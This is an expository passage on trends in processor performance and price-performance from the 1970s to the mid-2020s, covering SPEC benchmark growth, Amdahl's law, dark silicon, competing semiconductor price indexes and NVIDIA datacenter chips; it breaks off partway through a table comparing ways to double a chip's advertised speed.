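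The best-known series is in *Computer Architecture*, a textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson, who update the series in each edition. The latest edition (Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, 2025) follows the fastest processors from 1978 to the early 2020s. Its opening chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, gives growth rates for five periods.

In *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012), Preshing collected 5,052 test results for 715 processor models and drew a line by eye through the mainstream ones. Flamm ran regressions on the scores of Intel desktop processors. Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) fitted a trend to all the systems tested with each version of the benchmark, which gives the growth in the average machine's performance. The table shows their results for integer programs as ordinary yearly percentages.

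| Source | Machines | Rapid growth | Slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hennessy and colleagues | Fastest | 52% (1986–2003) | 23% (2003–2011), 12% (2011–2015), 9% (since 2015) |
| Preshing | Mainstream | 52% (1996–2004) | 21% (2004–2012) |
| Flamm | Intel desktop | 58% (1995–2000) | 33–34% (2000–2004), 17% (2005–2016) |
| Shape of Code | Average | 26% (tests from 1995) | 14% (from 2000), 14% (from 2007), 10.5% (from 2017) |

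All four show that growth slowed by about half or more in the early 2000s. At the textbook's rates, the fastest processors became about 15 times faster between 2003 and 2022, whereas they would have become almost 3,000 times faster had the earlier rate of 52% a year continued.

The textbook also puts growth before 1986 at only 25% a year. Single-processor speed therefore accelerated at almost the same time as Nordhaus's cost series, which probably explains a large part of the acceleration he found. Hennessy and colleagues attribute the faster growth in processor speed to the microprocessor and to new designs with simpler instructions.

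### Why the estimates differ

Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, can now split some tasks among several cores automatically. Since 2007 the fastest scores in the textbook's chart have come from tests with this feature turned on, so they don't strictly measure one core. Preshing kept such tests but removed the six programs that benefited most, because discarding the tests entirely would have left him with no results for Intel's main processor families. Leaving the six programs in raised most of the newer scores by up to 25%, which hardly changed his conclusions and is small next to the 4.6-fold gain he found for 2004–2012. Automatic parallelization therefore cannot explain much of the growth in those years.

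Changes in the tests may matter more. Flamm's growth rates fall when SPEC introduces a new version. In the 2000 version, he found that growth slowed by less than one percentage point after 2004, even though clock rates had just stalled. The big drop to 17% appears only in the 2006 version. Part of the measured slowdown may therefore reflect the new programs, which often process more data and may spend more time waiting for memory. The version changes also make the slowdown harder to date. Flamm and Shape of Code both show it starting in 2000, when a new version came out, whereas clock rates stalled in 2003 or 2004.

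Measuring the average machine instead of the best should give the same growth rate if the range of machines on sale stays the same. But before 2000, Shape of Code finds only half the growth for the average that the textbook finds for the best. Probably either the mix of tested systems changed or the two methods of linking SPEC versions gave different results.

Some of the rapid progress in PCs also came from catching up with more expensive machines. Until 2002, workstations that cost $10,000 or more ran floating-point programs up to eight times as fast as ordinary PCs. Preshing found that mainstream processors' speed on these programs grew by 64% a year before 2004, compared with about 53% for the fastest machines in the textbook. After 2004, the floating-point speed of PCs grew by 21% a year, the same rate as their integer speed.

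Estimates of the most recent rates have been corrected the most. The textbook's previous edition, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), reported growth of 3.5% a year since 2015, a doubling time of 20 years. It had only a few years of data and too few results from the 2017 tests to plot. With more data, the estimate rose to 9%, a doubling time of eight years, and Shape of Code's 10.5% supports the higher figure.

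Future SPEC results will be less useful for measuring single-core speed. According to *SPEC CPU* (2026), 9 of the 13 integer programs and all 13 floating-point programs in the new version's speed tests run in parallel.

None of these scores takes price into account, so they can't show whether prices fell fast enough to make up for the slower growth in speed.

### Clock speed and work per tick

The time a program takes is the product of three numbers:

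time = instructions × clock ticks per instruction × length of a tick

Higher clock rates shorten each clock tick, and better processor designs reduce the number of ticks per instruction. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at 740,000 ticks a second and completed 92,000 instructions a second, according to *Trends in Processor Architecture* (González, 2018). That is eight ticks per instruction. Later processors could complete four or more instructions per tick.

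The 2019 edition of the textbook gives growth rates for clock speed, so the two effects can be separated. The last column below is total growth divided by clock growth. It includes better compilers and faster memory as well as processor design.

| Period | Growth in speed | Growth in clock rate | Remaining growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 22% | under 15% | at least 6% |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | almost 40% | about 9% |
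| 2003–2011 | 23% | under 2% | about 21% |

Faster clocks account for about four fifths of the growth in single-thread speed between 1986 and 2003, measured in logarithms, and for very little of the growth afterward. Everything else improved faster after 2003 than before, so the stall in clock speeds accounts for the whole slowdown.

The jump from 9% to 21% is partly a recovery of earlier losses in work done per clock tick. Before 2004, designers raised clock rates by dividing each instruction into more, shorter steps, which often reduced the work done per tick. The processors in Preshing's data show how much they could regain by using fewer, longer steps.

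| Processor | Date | Clock rate (GHz) | Score | Score per GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium 4 | February 2004 | 3.2 | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| Core 2 Duo E6300 | July 2006 | 1.87 | 11.4 | 6.1 |
| Pentium G850 | June 2011 | 2.9 | 31.7 | 10.9 |

The Core 2 Duo was 41% faster than the Pentium 4, although its clock was 42% slower. By 2011 an inexpensive Pentium did more than four times as much work per clock cycle as the 2004 model.

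This source of growth has limits too. To complete several instructions per tick, a processor must work on many at once. It therefore has to predict which way the program will go at each branch, a point where the next instruction depends on an earlier result. Hennessy describes a processor that starts four instructions per tick and takes 15 steps to finish each one, so it has about 60 instructions in progress, including about 15 branches. For all 15 predictions to be right 90% of the time, each must be right 99.3% of the time (0.993^15 = 0.90). After a wrong prediction, the processor discards the work that followed, wasting the energy it used.

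For recent years it is hard to tell which improvements matter most. *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts* (2024) found that after 2000 no single hardware feature clearly explains the growth in SPEC integer scores. A regression in Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* covers 9,161 results from 2017 to 2024:

score ∝ (memory bandwidth)^0.72 × (clock frequency)^0.2

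Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can fetch from memory per second. Across the machines on sale, the score varies by a factor of two with bandwidth but by only about 22% with frequency. Jones concludes that clock frequency hardly matters. The regression doesn't establish this, because newer systems have larger caches and better cores as well as faster memory. He controls for the processor family, but a family such as Intel's Xeon Gold covers several generations. The bandwidth term may therefore capture much of the general progress from one generation to the next.

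### More cores and Amdahl's law

When clock rates stalled, chipmakers were still getting more transistors from each generation, and they used them to add cores. Using more, slower cores also saves power, because a core's power use rises faster than its speed. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues fitted a curve of power against performance for processors made at the 45 nm node. On that curve, a core with a SPEC score of 20 uses 9.6 watts and one with a score of 40 uses 29.6. Two of the slower cores can therefore do as much work as the faster one with about a third less power, if the work can be divided between them.

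Amdahl's law gives the gain when only part of a program can be divided:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

Here s is the share of the original running time spent on work that must run on one core, and n is the number of cores. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds on one core, and 10 of those seconds are work that cannot be divided among cores. On eight cores, the other 90 seconds shrink to 11.25, so the program takes 21.25 seconds and runs 4.7 times as fast. On 64 cores it takes 11.4 seconds and runs 8.8 times as fast, and adding more cores can never bring the time below 10 seconds.

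| Share that must run on one core | Speedup with 8 cores | Speedup with 64 cores | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1% | 7.5 | 39 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 60 | 1,000 |

For programs in the first two rows, the end of rapid single-core progress is a serious loss. Software companies can sometimes rewrite a program to reduce the share of work that can't be split among cores, but Flamm points out that this costs more than buying a faster chip used to.

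Amdahl's law applies to a fixed amount of work. A web server with twice as many cores can serve about twice as many visitors, because each request is a separate job, even if no single visitor gets a faster response. Scientists with more cores can often run a more detailed simulation in the same time. The single-core slowdown matters little for such work, or for training AI models, because thousands of small processing units can do most of the calculations at once.

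### The dark-silicon projection

Adding cores also runs into the power limit. If the voltage and clock rate stay the same, power per unit area rises by 40% per generation, and eventually a chip cannot run all its cores at full speed without overheating. Engineers use the term "dark silicon" for the part of the chip that must stay off.

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues estimated how much this would restrict progress over five generations, from the 45 nm chips of 2008 to 8 nm chips, which they expected in 2018. Their model fixed the core area at 111 square millimetres and the power limit at 125 watts. They tried 800 chip designs, including some that resembled graphics processors, and picked the best one for each of 12 parallel programs. Between 75% and 99.99% of the work in these programs could be divided among cores.

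The results depended on how much transistors would improve.

| | Official industry roadmap | Conservative forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in clock frequency per generation | 31% | 6% |
| Fall in power per generation | 35% | 23% |
| Total speedup over ten years | 7.9 times | 3.7 times |
| Yearly growth | 23% | 14% |

If performance had doubled with each generation, the speedup would have been 32-fold. On the roadmap's assumptions, more than half of an 8 nm chip would be dark. Power was only part of the problem. When the researchers raised the power limit to 500 watts, 8 of the 12 programs still ran no more than ten times as fast, because too little of their work could be divided among cores. The best design had 442 cores, but 35 were enough for 90% of its speedup.

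The roadmap's clock rates, on which the 7.9-fold projection depended, proved far too optimistic. The model started from a core running at 3.2 gigahertz. At 8 nm, that core would have reached 12.3 gigahertz under the roadmap and 4.3 gigahertz under the conservative forecast. The fastest processors in the textbook's chart, from the early 2020s, reach 5.1 gigahertz in short bursts.

The conservative forecast was too pessimistic about individual cores. The researchers assumed that cores would not do more work per clock cycle, so they predicted that each core would gain only 34% in speed in ten years. In the textbook's series, single-processor performance grew almost fourfold between 2008 and 2018, although parallelizing compilers account for some of this growth. These two errors work in opposite directions. Properly testing the 3.7-fold figure would require running the same 12 programs on a 2018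 chip of the same size and power.

The power limit was real, but chipmakers mostly slowed cores down instead of switching them off. Hennessy's example is a 24-core Intel server processor with a limit of 165 watts. One core can run at 3.4 gigahertz, but running all of them at that speed would take 255 watts, so together they run at 2.2 gigahertz. The chip loses about a third of its potential speed, as if eight of its cores were switched off. He estimated that a 64-core successor at 7 nm could run 46 cores at full speed within 180 watts, with the other 28% switched off.

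Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues also asked whether core counts might stop growing as early as 2014. Core counts kept growing, at least in servers, which they had not modelled directly. AMD's largest server processor of 2024 has 192 cores. It can draw 500 watts, four times the limit in the model, and its buyers have enough separate jobs to keep the cores busy.

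## Chip prices after 2000: did the cost of computing slow down

Most researchers who combine benchmark scores with prices find that the price-performance of ordinary processors grew more slowly after about 2005, and hardly at all for a few years in the mid-2010s. They disagree widely about the size of the slowdown. One study found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 42% a year in the early 2010s, while another, using the same Intel price lists, found a fall of 3.5% a year.

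### Processor performance per dollar from 2000 to 2022

Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, but only for processors. They matched SPEC scores from the 2000, 2006 and 2017 versions of the benchmarks to processor prices from three websites. SPEC's speed scores measure how fast a machine runs one copy of each program, and its throughput scores measure how much work it does running several copies at once. The table gives the yearly growth of price-performance as a base-10 logarithmic rate, with the doubling time in brackets. Coyle and Hampton chose the break dates themselves.

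| Benchmark | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer throughput | 0.254 (1.2 years) | 0.109 (2.8 years) | 0.051 (5.9 years) |
| Integer speed | 0.110 (2.7 years) | 0.062 (4.8 years) | 0.024 (12.5 years) |
| Floating-point throughput | 0.260 (1.2 years) | 0.104 (2.9 years) | 0.042 (7.2 years) |
| Floating-point speed | 0.155 (1.9 years) | 0.083 (3.6 years) | −0.061 (halves in 5 years) |

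At these rates, integer throughput per dollar rose 530-fold over the whole period, while integer speed per dollar rose only 22-fold. Extra cores account for much of the difference.

The last figure for integer speed is not distinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.009 to 0.057, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight rise in cost to a doubling time of about five years. Floating-point speed per dollar fell after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing raised the price of chips suited to it, and that shortages during the pandemic raised prices further. But the slowdown had begun before the pandemic.

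### When the slowdown began

The date matters to economists because productivity growth slowed in many countries in the mid-2000s. If computing kept getting cheaper at the old rate until 2015, slower progress in hardware cannot have caused that slowdown. Coyle and Hampton take this view, writing in their abstract that the decline in cost has slowed since the mid-2010s "but not earlier".

Their main results do not support this. All of the four series except integer speed slow significantly in 2005. The average rate across all four falls from 0.195 to 0.090, so the doubling time rises from 1.5 to 3.4 years.

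The abstract is closer to the results of a check in the appendix, where the researchers moved the breaks to 2006, 2013 and 2017. With these breaks, price-performance doubles on average every 2.0 years before 2006 and every 2.4 years from 2006 to 2013. It stops growing between 2013 and 2017, then doubles every 4.7 years. None of the four series shows a statistically significant slowdown in 2006 at the 5% level, but three slow sharply in 2013.

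The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. In the second version, progress was fairly rapid for about eight of the ten years from 2005 to 2015 and zero for the other two, for an average of 0.10 a year. The first version gives 0.09 for the same decade. A line that can bend only in 2005 and 2015 makes part of a slowdown that began in 2013 appear to begin in 2005. The data clearly show that progress slowed between 2000 and 2015, but the evidence for a break in 2005 is weak.

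In the larger set of scores without prices, integer throughput grew by 32% a year before 2005, 42% a year in the next decade and 20% a year after 2015. Throughput per dollar slowed in 2005 even though throughput sped up, so prices must have changed direction. The difference between the two growth rates implies that the processors in a tested machine became about 26% cheaper each year before 2005 and about 10% more expensive each year from 2005 to 2015. The estimate is rough because the researchers had 7,921 scores for integer throughput but prices for only 299 of the processor configurations. A change in the kinds of machines with known prices could produce the same pattern. SPEC results also come mainly from high-end servers, so they may not represent what most buyers paid.

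### Adding graphics processors and cloud computing

Graphics processors improved faster. Using data on 470 of them from the research group Epoch AI, Coyle and Hampton found that 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.1 years from 2006 to 2015 and every 3.7 years from 2015 to 2022. They also combined graphics processors and ordinary processors into one index. Nobody had figures for how much computing people did on each, so they tried three assumptions about the share done on graphics processors.

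| Assumed share of graphics processors | Share at the end | Yearly rate, 2015–2022 (base 10) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.014 | 21 years |
| 1% in 2006, growing 10% a year | 5% | 0.019 | 16 years |
| Trend among the 500 fastest supercomputers | 45% | 0.059 | 5.1 years |
| 1% in 2006, growing 30% a year | 50% | 0.083 | 3.6 years |

The result for recent years depends almost entirely on how much weight graphics processors get. Adding them removes most of the slowdown after 2015 if their share is large, but makes little difference if it is small.

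The fastest-growing index combines graphics processors and ordinary processors, yet it improves at 0.083 a year, slightly faster than graphics processors alone (0.081) and much faster than ordinary processors (0.014). An average of two falling costs can fall faster than both only if the weights change. With breaks in 2013 and 2017, the combined index improves at 0.127 a year after 2017, while each kind of chip improves at only about 0.06. About half of the measured progress in that period therefore comes from the assumption that people moved their work to the cheaper kind of chip.

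Suppose a calculation costs $10 on an ordinary processor and $1 on a graphics processor, and neither price changes. If the share of calculations done on graphics processors rises from 10% to 50%, the average cost falls from $9.10 to $5.50. A company that moves its work saves money, but neither chip has become better value, and a company that already did all its work on graphics processors gains nothing. An index that averages costs this way may describe the cost of computing across the economy, but it is a poor basis for forecasting the price-performance of AI chips.

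Coyle and Hampton tracked Amazon's hourly charges in Britain for two popular types of rented cloud server from 2010 to 2022, adjusted for inflation and hardware speed. Prices fell fastest around late 2013, when new competition reached the British market, and more slowly from the mid-2010s. The timing suggests that part of the fall came from competition, which can reduce prices even if the hardware stays the same. Cloud prices are not part of the combined index.

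### The official index and Intel's list prices

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' price index for microprocessors fell by almost half each year in 2000–2005, faster than Coyle and Hampton's measure, which fell by 36% a year. They concluded that official figures had understated progress after comparing their results with a different official index, which fell by only 6% a year. That index covers "other semiconductor devices", including wafers and heat sinks.

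The microprocessor index later almost stopped falling. According to Flamm, it fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2007, 11% a year from 2007 to 2011 and 3% a year from 2011 to early 2015. The bureau stopped publishing it in April 2015, apparently to protect confidential data.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel argue in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2017) that most of this slowdown is a measurement error. The bureau apparently used a matched-model price index, which follows the price of the same product over time. This works if a manufacturer cuts the price of old chips when better ones arrive. Suppose a chip sells for $200, and a year later a new chip that is 40% faster also sells for $200. If the old chip's price drops to $143, the two chips are equally good value, and the index correctly shows a fall of 29%. If the old chip stays at $200, the index shows no change, although a buyer of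 the new chip gets 40% more speed for the same money.

Intel's list prices became less likely to fall soon after a chip's introduction. Intel cut the price within four quarters of introduction for every desktop chip introduced in 2000 and 2001, about 60% of those introduced in 2004–2009, and about 20% of those introduced in 2010–2012. Intel may have stopped cutting prices, or it may have given large customers discounts that its lists did not show. Byrne and colleagues could not tell which, because Intel does not publish what customers pay.

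They therefore built a hedonic price index, which adjusts for quality by estimating what each product characteristic is worth. For each pair of neighbouring years, they fitted

ln(price) = a + b × ln(SPEC score) + d × (1 in the second year, 0 in the first)

b measures how steeply price rises with performance, and d is the change in price for a chip of given performance. They used only prices from each chip's first four quarters on sale, before hidden discounts or falling sales could distort them much. For comparison, they ran the same regression with prices from a chip's whole time on sale, and again with technical characteristics, such as clock speed, cores and memory, in place of the SPEC score. The table shows the yearly fall in quality-adjusted prices.

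| Measure of quality | Prices used | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC score | First four quarters | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| SPEC score | All | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Technical characteristics | First four quarters | 41% | 18% | 14% |
| Technical characteristics | All | 41% | 25% | 12% |
| Official index (same chip over time) | | 48% | 26% | 6% |

All five methods agree up to 2004, while Intel was still cutting the prices of old chips and clock speed was still a good guide to performance. After that they diverge. Byrne and colleagues prefer the method in the top row, which shows no slowdown. They point out that the regression with technical characteristics implies chips did not improve between 2010 and 2013, although SPEC scores kept rising.

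### Flamm's reply

Flamm used the same Intel price lists but reached the opposite conclusion. He estimated a separate regression for each pair of neighbouring lists, using over a dozen characteristics, including power use and a term for each architecture, or family of processor designs. He also built a matched-model index and collected prices from online shops. These are the yearly price falls he found.

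| Period | Hedonic, list prices | Matched-model, list prices | Hedonic, shop prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 1998 – Dec 2001 | 71.5% | 64.0% | |
| Dec 2001 – Apr 2004 | 49.6% | 48.9% | 40.2% |
| Apr 2004 – Jan 2006 | 9.6% | 10.7% | 4.6% |
| Jan 2006 – Jan 2009 | 35.4% | 31.5% | 19.9% |
| Jan 2009 – Nov 2010 | 13.3% | 6.2% | 15.9% |
| Nov 2010 – July 2014 | 3.5% | 2.3% | |

When prices fall 42% a year, the quality a dollar buys doubles every 15 months, but when they fall 3.5% a year, doubling takes more than 19 years.

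His main objection is that a SPEC score leaves out things that affect a chip's price, such as power use, built-in graphics and manufacturing cost. To show how much this can matter, he simulated a market in which the price of any given chip falls by $10. A regression with the right characteristics correctly estimated the $10 fall, but one with speed alone estimated a fall of $75. He also cites a 2017 study by Steve Sawyer and Alvin So, who first reproduced the rapid fall in prices using SPEC scores and early prices. When they added technical characteristics, the fall became much smaller, and statistical tests rejected the model without them.

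The choice of early prices is also open to question. Intel's expert said in an antitrust case that production of a new processor starts at low volumes and takes three to five quarters to build up. An index limited to the first four quarters may therefore give most weight to chips that few people had bought.

Flamm looked for hidden discounts by comparing list prices with advertised shop prices for 163 processors between 2000 and 2010. If Intel had started to discount older chips secretly, shop prices should have fallen relative to list prices as a chip aged. He found no significant change after 2006. Byrne and colleagues answer that Intel could have limited its discounts to large computer makers, which do not buy from online shops. They cite a report that Intel's rebates to Dell totaled $4.3 billion in 2003–2007. The shop data also end in 2010, just before list prices became almost completely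 rigid.

### How each index can mislead

The preferred index of Byrne and colleagues probably overstates the growth of performance per dollar because of the coefficient b, which relates a chip's price to its performance. Until 2003, b was close to 1, so a chip that was 10% faster cost about 10% more. From then on, b was between 2.1 and 4.0, and typically about 2.6, so a chip that was 10% faster cost about 28% more. If every chip becomes 10% faster and prices stay the same, the cost of a computation falls by 9%. An index with b = 1 also falls by 9%, but an index with b = 2.6 falls by 22%. This helps to explain how the index could keep falling at 42% a year while performance growth slowed.

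The higher coefficient may accurately measure what buyers would pay for a faster chip, or it may reflect other features that fast chips tend to have, as Flamm would expect. In either case, an index that gives extra value to speed does not measure computations per dollar.

Flamm's index has the opposite weakness. It includes a term for each architecture, so any advantage of a new architecture over the old one goes into that term instead of the price change. If Intel introduces a design that is 30% faster at the same price and then leaves all prices alone, the index does not fall. A matched-model index has the same flaw, and the two columns of list-price results are indeed close together.

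A cruder calculation avoids both problems by dividing the price of new chips by their performance. Byrne and colleagues found that the average list price of newly introduced chips with SPEC scores fell by 11% a year over 2000–2013, with no sign of a slowdown. Performance grew by 41% a year in 2000–2004. From 2004 to 2013, throughput grew by 29% a year, while Flamm found growth of 17% in integer speed and 25% in floating-point speed, or about 21% on average. The cost of a unit of performance therefore fell by

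1 − 0.89 / 1.41 = 37% a year before 2004

and afterwards by 26% (for speed) to 31% (for throughput). Performance per dollar doubled every year and a half at first and about every two years later, so there was a slowdown, but a moderate one.

Even this may be too favourable. The average launch price of chips with SPEC scores fell from $511 in 2000–2004 to $210 in 2010–2013, while that of chips without scores fell only from $198 to $170, or less than 2% a year. If those cheaper chips gained speed at the same 21% a year, their cost per unit of performance fell by about 19% a year, and their performance per dollar took more than three years to double.

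Prices of other chips, which do not depend on Intel's price lists, also fell more slowly. Memory is easier to compare over time than processors, so its prices need less adjustment for quality. South Korea's export prices for DRAM fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose by 2% a year until 2016. Quality-adjusted prices for contract chip manufacturing fell by 16% in 2005 but only 8% in 2010. Intel's chief executive reported in 2016 that people were replacing their computers every five or six years instead of every four. Flamm takes all this as evidence of a general slowdown, and that conclusion is more convincing than his exact figures for Intel.

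### The acceleration of the 1990s

The slowdown looks especially large because chip prices had fallen so fast in the late 1990s. In 2001 the economist Dale Jorgenson linked that rapid fall to the shift from three-year to two-year chip generations. The official price index for microprocessors fell by about 50% a year between 1995 and 1999. Prices of DRAM memory chips fell by 17% a year in 1990–1995 and 46% a year in 1995–1999, although trade disputes had kept them high until the middle of the decade.

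More frequent generations cannot explain all of this, since on their own they raise the yearly fall in the cost of a transistor only from 21% to 29%. Performance also depends on how well processors use their transistors. In *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, Pillai tried to separate the two contributions by measuring how fast Intel's processors improved and comparing the results with quality-adjusted price falls from earlier studies.

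| Period | Yearly growth of Intel's performance | Yearly fall in quality-adjusted prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–1989 | 28% | 21% (1986–1989) |
| 1990–2000 | 50% | 47% (1990–1999) |
| 2001–2008 | 23% | 40.5% (2001–2004) |

In Pillai's model, equipment makers such as Nikon and ASML produce a stream of innovations that each make transistors a little smaller. Installing new equipment is expensive, so a processor company waits until several innovations have accumulated. The performance of its chips is

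performance = constant × Tᵅ / ℓ

where ℓ is the length of a transistor, T is the number of transistors, and α measures how much a design gains from having more of them. The division by ℓ stands for faster switching. On a chip of fixed size, T grows in proportion to 1/ℓ², so performance grows in proportion to (1/ℓ)^(1 + 2α).

Pillai estimated α at 0.53 before 1990, 0.78 in the 1990s and 0.14 after 2000. By these estimates, making transistors 30% shorter raised performance by a factor of 2.1 before 1990, 2.5 in the 1990s and 1.6 after 2000. He also estimated that equipment innovations arrived 2.13 times as often in the 1990s as before, and that this rate barely changed after 2000. He concluded that faster innovation in equipment caused the acceleration and less effective use of transistors caused the slowdown.

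The estimates fit the slowdown well, implying that the growth rate after 2000 was 49% of its previous level, when it was actually 46%. They overestimate the acceleration, probably because the model treats all innovations as equally large. More frequent innovations (a factor of 2.13) and better designs (1.24) together imply that growth became 2.6 times as fast, but it became only 1.8 times as fast. Before 1990, each new generation of Intel's equipment reduced transistor length by about 40% on average, compared with 30% later. Adjusting for this lowers the contribution of equipment from 2.13 to about 1.5 and the predicted acceleration to 1.85, close to the actual 1.8. Equipment still contributed more than design, but the difference is smaller than Pillai's estimates suggest.

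His explanation of the slowdown also needs correcting. In his model, smaller transistors always switch faster in practice, but clock rates stopped rising around 2004 because of heat. The total exponent after 2000 is 1 + 2 × 0.14 = 1.28. If shrinking transistors no longer raised speed directly, the whole 1.28 would have to come from having more of them, and α would be 0.64, between its values for the two earlier periods. Designers may have used additional transistors about as well as before, and the slowdown may have come from the loss of faster switching. Since clock rates still rose in the first few years of the period, the true value of α is probably somewhat lower than 0.64.

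### How much was profit margins

The model cannot show whether margins contributed, because Pillai assumes that Intel always adds the same percentage to its costs. The economists Ana Aizcorbe, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel had warned in 2008 that a change in demand or competition can affect a price index and be mistaken for a change in technology.

His figures allow a rough breakdown of the price decline in the 1990s. If the average price of a processor had stayed the same, performance growth of 50% a year would have reduced the price of a unit of performance by 33% a year. In logarithms, that is about two thirds of the 47% annual fall in the price indexes. The remaining third probably came from some combination of lower margins and indexes in which, as in the later one by Byrne and colleagues, a processor's value rises more than proportionally with its speed. An earlier study by Aizcorbe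 found that the average cost of making a processor rose slightly between 1993 and 1999, so lower manufacturing costs are unlikely to explain it.

Flamm reports that in 2010 Intel began a determined and partly successful effort to raise its profit margins and average prices, helped by the weakness of its rival AMD. As a result, buyers would have received less of the benefit of cheaper transistors, even if manufacturing had improved as fast as before.

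But higher margins can slow the fall in prices only for a time. Suppose a chip of given quality costs 16% less to make each year, but its price falls by only 3.5%. A company that starts with a gross margin of 50% then reaches 70% in less than four years. This cannot continue for long, because a margin cannot exceed 100%. Once margins stop rising, prices fall as fast as costs again. A rise in margins is therefore a one-time increase in prices relative to costs, but in a short series it looks like a change in the rate of decline. The stagnation that Coyle and Hampton found in 2013–2017 and the partial recovery afterwards could include such an increase, although improvement after 2017 was only about half as fast as in 2006–2013.

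Intel's published costs are too inconsistent to settle how large the effect was. In 2012 the company told investors that transistor costs had fallen by about 30% a year between 2001 and 2007 and by 18% a year since. In 2015 it reported declines of only 12–18% a year for 2001–2007, and its fastest improvement in the most recent generation. Flamm suspects that Intel had replaced measurements of real chips with a theoretical density. Even on Intel's own figures, the delay to its 10 nm generation slowed the expected fall in transistor costs from 21% a year to less than 10%.

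## AI chips: performance per dollar from 2006 to 2026

Ordinary processors improved slowly after 2005, but the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's datacenter chips doubled about every two years from 2007 to 2025. Perhaps half of that growth came from new matrix units and shorter number formats, and designers can make each of these changes only once. In 2026 a shortage of AI chips and memory raised rental prices sharply, while announced increases in purchase prices were much smaller.

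### How parallel chips kept getting faster

The end of Dennard scaling stopped clock rates from rising, but engineers could still make chips do more calculations at the same time. AI models mostly multiply matrices, which is easy to split among many cores. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns gives a million results, each of which takes 1,000 multiplications and doesn't depend on the others. Almost none of the work has to run on one core, so by Amdahl's law, adding cores raises speed almost in proportion.

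Cores for this kind of work can be simple because they do not need to predict branches, and a whole group can carry out the same instruction on different numbers. NVIDIA's H100 of 2022 has up to 16,896 such cores for 32-bit numbers, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, while AMD's largest server processor of 2024 has 192 far more complex ones. The H100's silicon holds 18,432 cores, and the spares can replace defective ones, so a single flaw rarely ruins the chip.

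In 2017 NVIDIA added matrix units, which it calls Tensor Cores, to its GPUs. An ordinary core does one multiplication and one addition per clock tick. The first matrix units each multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices and added a third in one tick, which takes 64 multiplications. Later units handle larger matrices.

Shorter number formats helped too. A 16-bit number takes up half as much memory as a 32-bit number and needs smaller circuits, so more circuits fit on a chip. NVIDIA's datacenter chips gained hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and for 4-bit arithmetic in 2024. Halving the length of the format usually doubles speed but reduces precision. Four bits can represent only 16 different values.

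Chips also grew larger. The machines that print patterns on silicon can expose only a limited area at once, and NVIDIA's chips came so close to this limit that the company began joining two pieces of silicon in one chip. Its B200 has two pieces of about 800 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI. The power drawn by NVIDIA's fastest chip rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025. Buyers pay for the extra silicon, so larger chips raise performance per chip more than performance per dollar.

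### NVIDIA's datacenter chips from 2007 to 2025

Del Sozzo, Fleming, Flamm and Thompson, all at MIT, collected data on 102 NVIDIA datacenter chips released between 2007 and 2025. They took peak speeds from the specifications, including matrix units where a chip had them, and fitted one exponential curve to each quantity. They used launch prices, not adjusted for inflation.

| Quantity | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
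|---|---|---|
| Launch price | 14.8% | 5.0 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 40.8% | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 31.3% | 2.5 years |
| Memory size per dollar | 9.0–11.4% | 6–8 years |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 4.6–7.8% | 9–15 years |

Prices are the weakest part of the data. NVIDIA rarely publishes them for these chips, and large customers negotiate their own. The researchers had to leave about a third of the chips out of the performance-per-dollar calculations. They also weighted all chips equally, regardless of how many were sold. Because they fitted a single straight line to 18 years of data on a logarithmic chart, their results cannot show whether the growth rate changed.

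Launch prices leave out running costs, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) warns about a similar chart. Leaving out electricity makes little difference. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 1,100-watt chip running all year uses about $770 of electricity, a few percent of the chip's price of $30,000 or more.

The result for 32-bit speed is close to those of other studies. In 2022 Epoch AI analysed 470 graphics processors from 2006 to 2021, including gaming cards, and found that their 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew by 33% a year. For 26 models that AI researchers had used, the doubling time was 2.07 years. The difference was not statistically significant, and Epoch suspected that it arose because laboratories had started to buy better chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues also cite work by Baily and colleagues, who found that the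 cost of a given speed fell by about 24% a year, equivalent to a 32% yearly rise in speed per dollar. However, the two studies found different rates of change for speed and price separately.

Memory bandwidth improved far more slowly than arithmetic speed. At the rates in the table, a dollar buys 31 times as much 16-bit speed after ten years but at most 2.1 times as much memory bandwidth. Suppose a chip can do 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and read 4 trillion bytes per second from memory. Each number takes two bytes, so the chip reads 2 trillion numbers per second and has to use each one in 500 operations to reach its peak speed. A program that uses each number only 50 times runs at a tenth of that speed, and faster arithmetic would not make it run faster.

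Peak speed can also understate progress. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Data Insights* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

### Gains that happen only once

Suppose a company sells a chip for $20,000 that does 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It could double the advertised speed of the next model in two ways.

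| | First chip | Successor with a shorter format | Successor with faster circuits |
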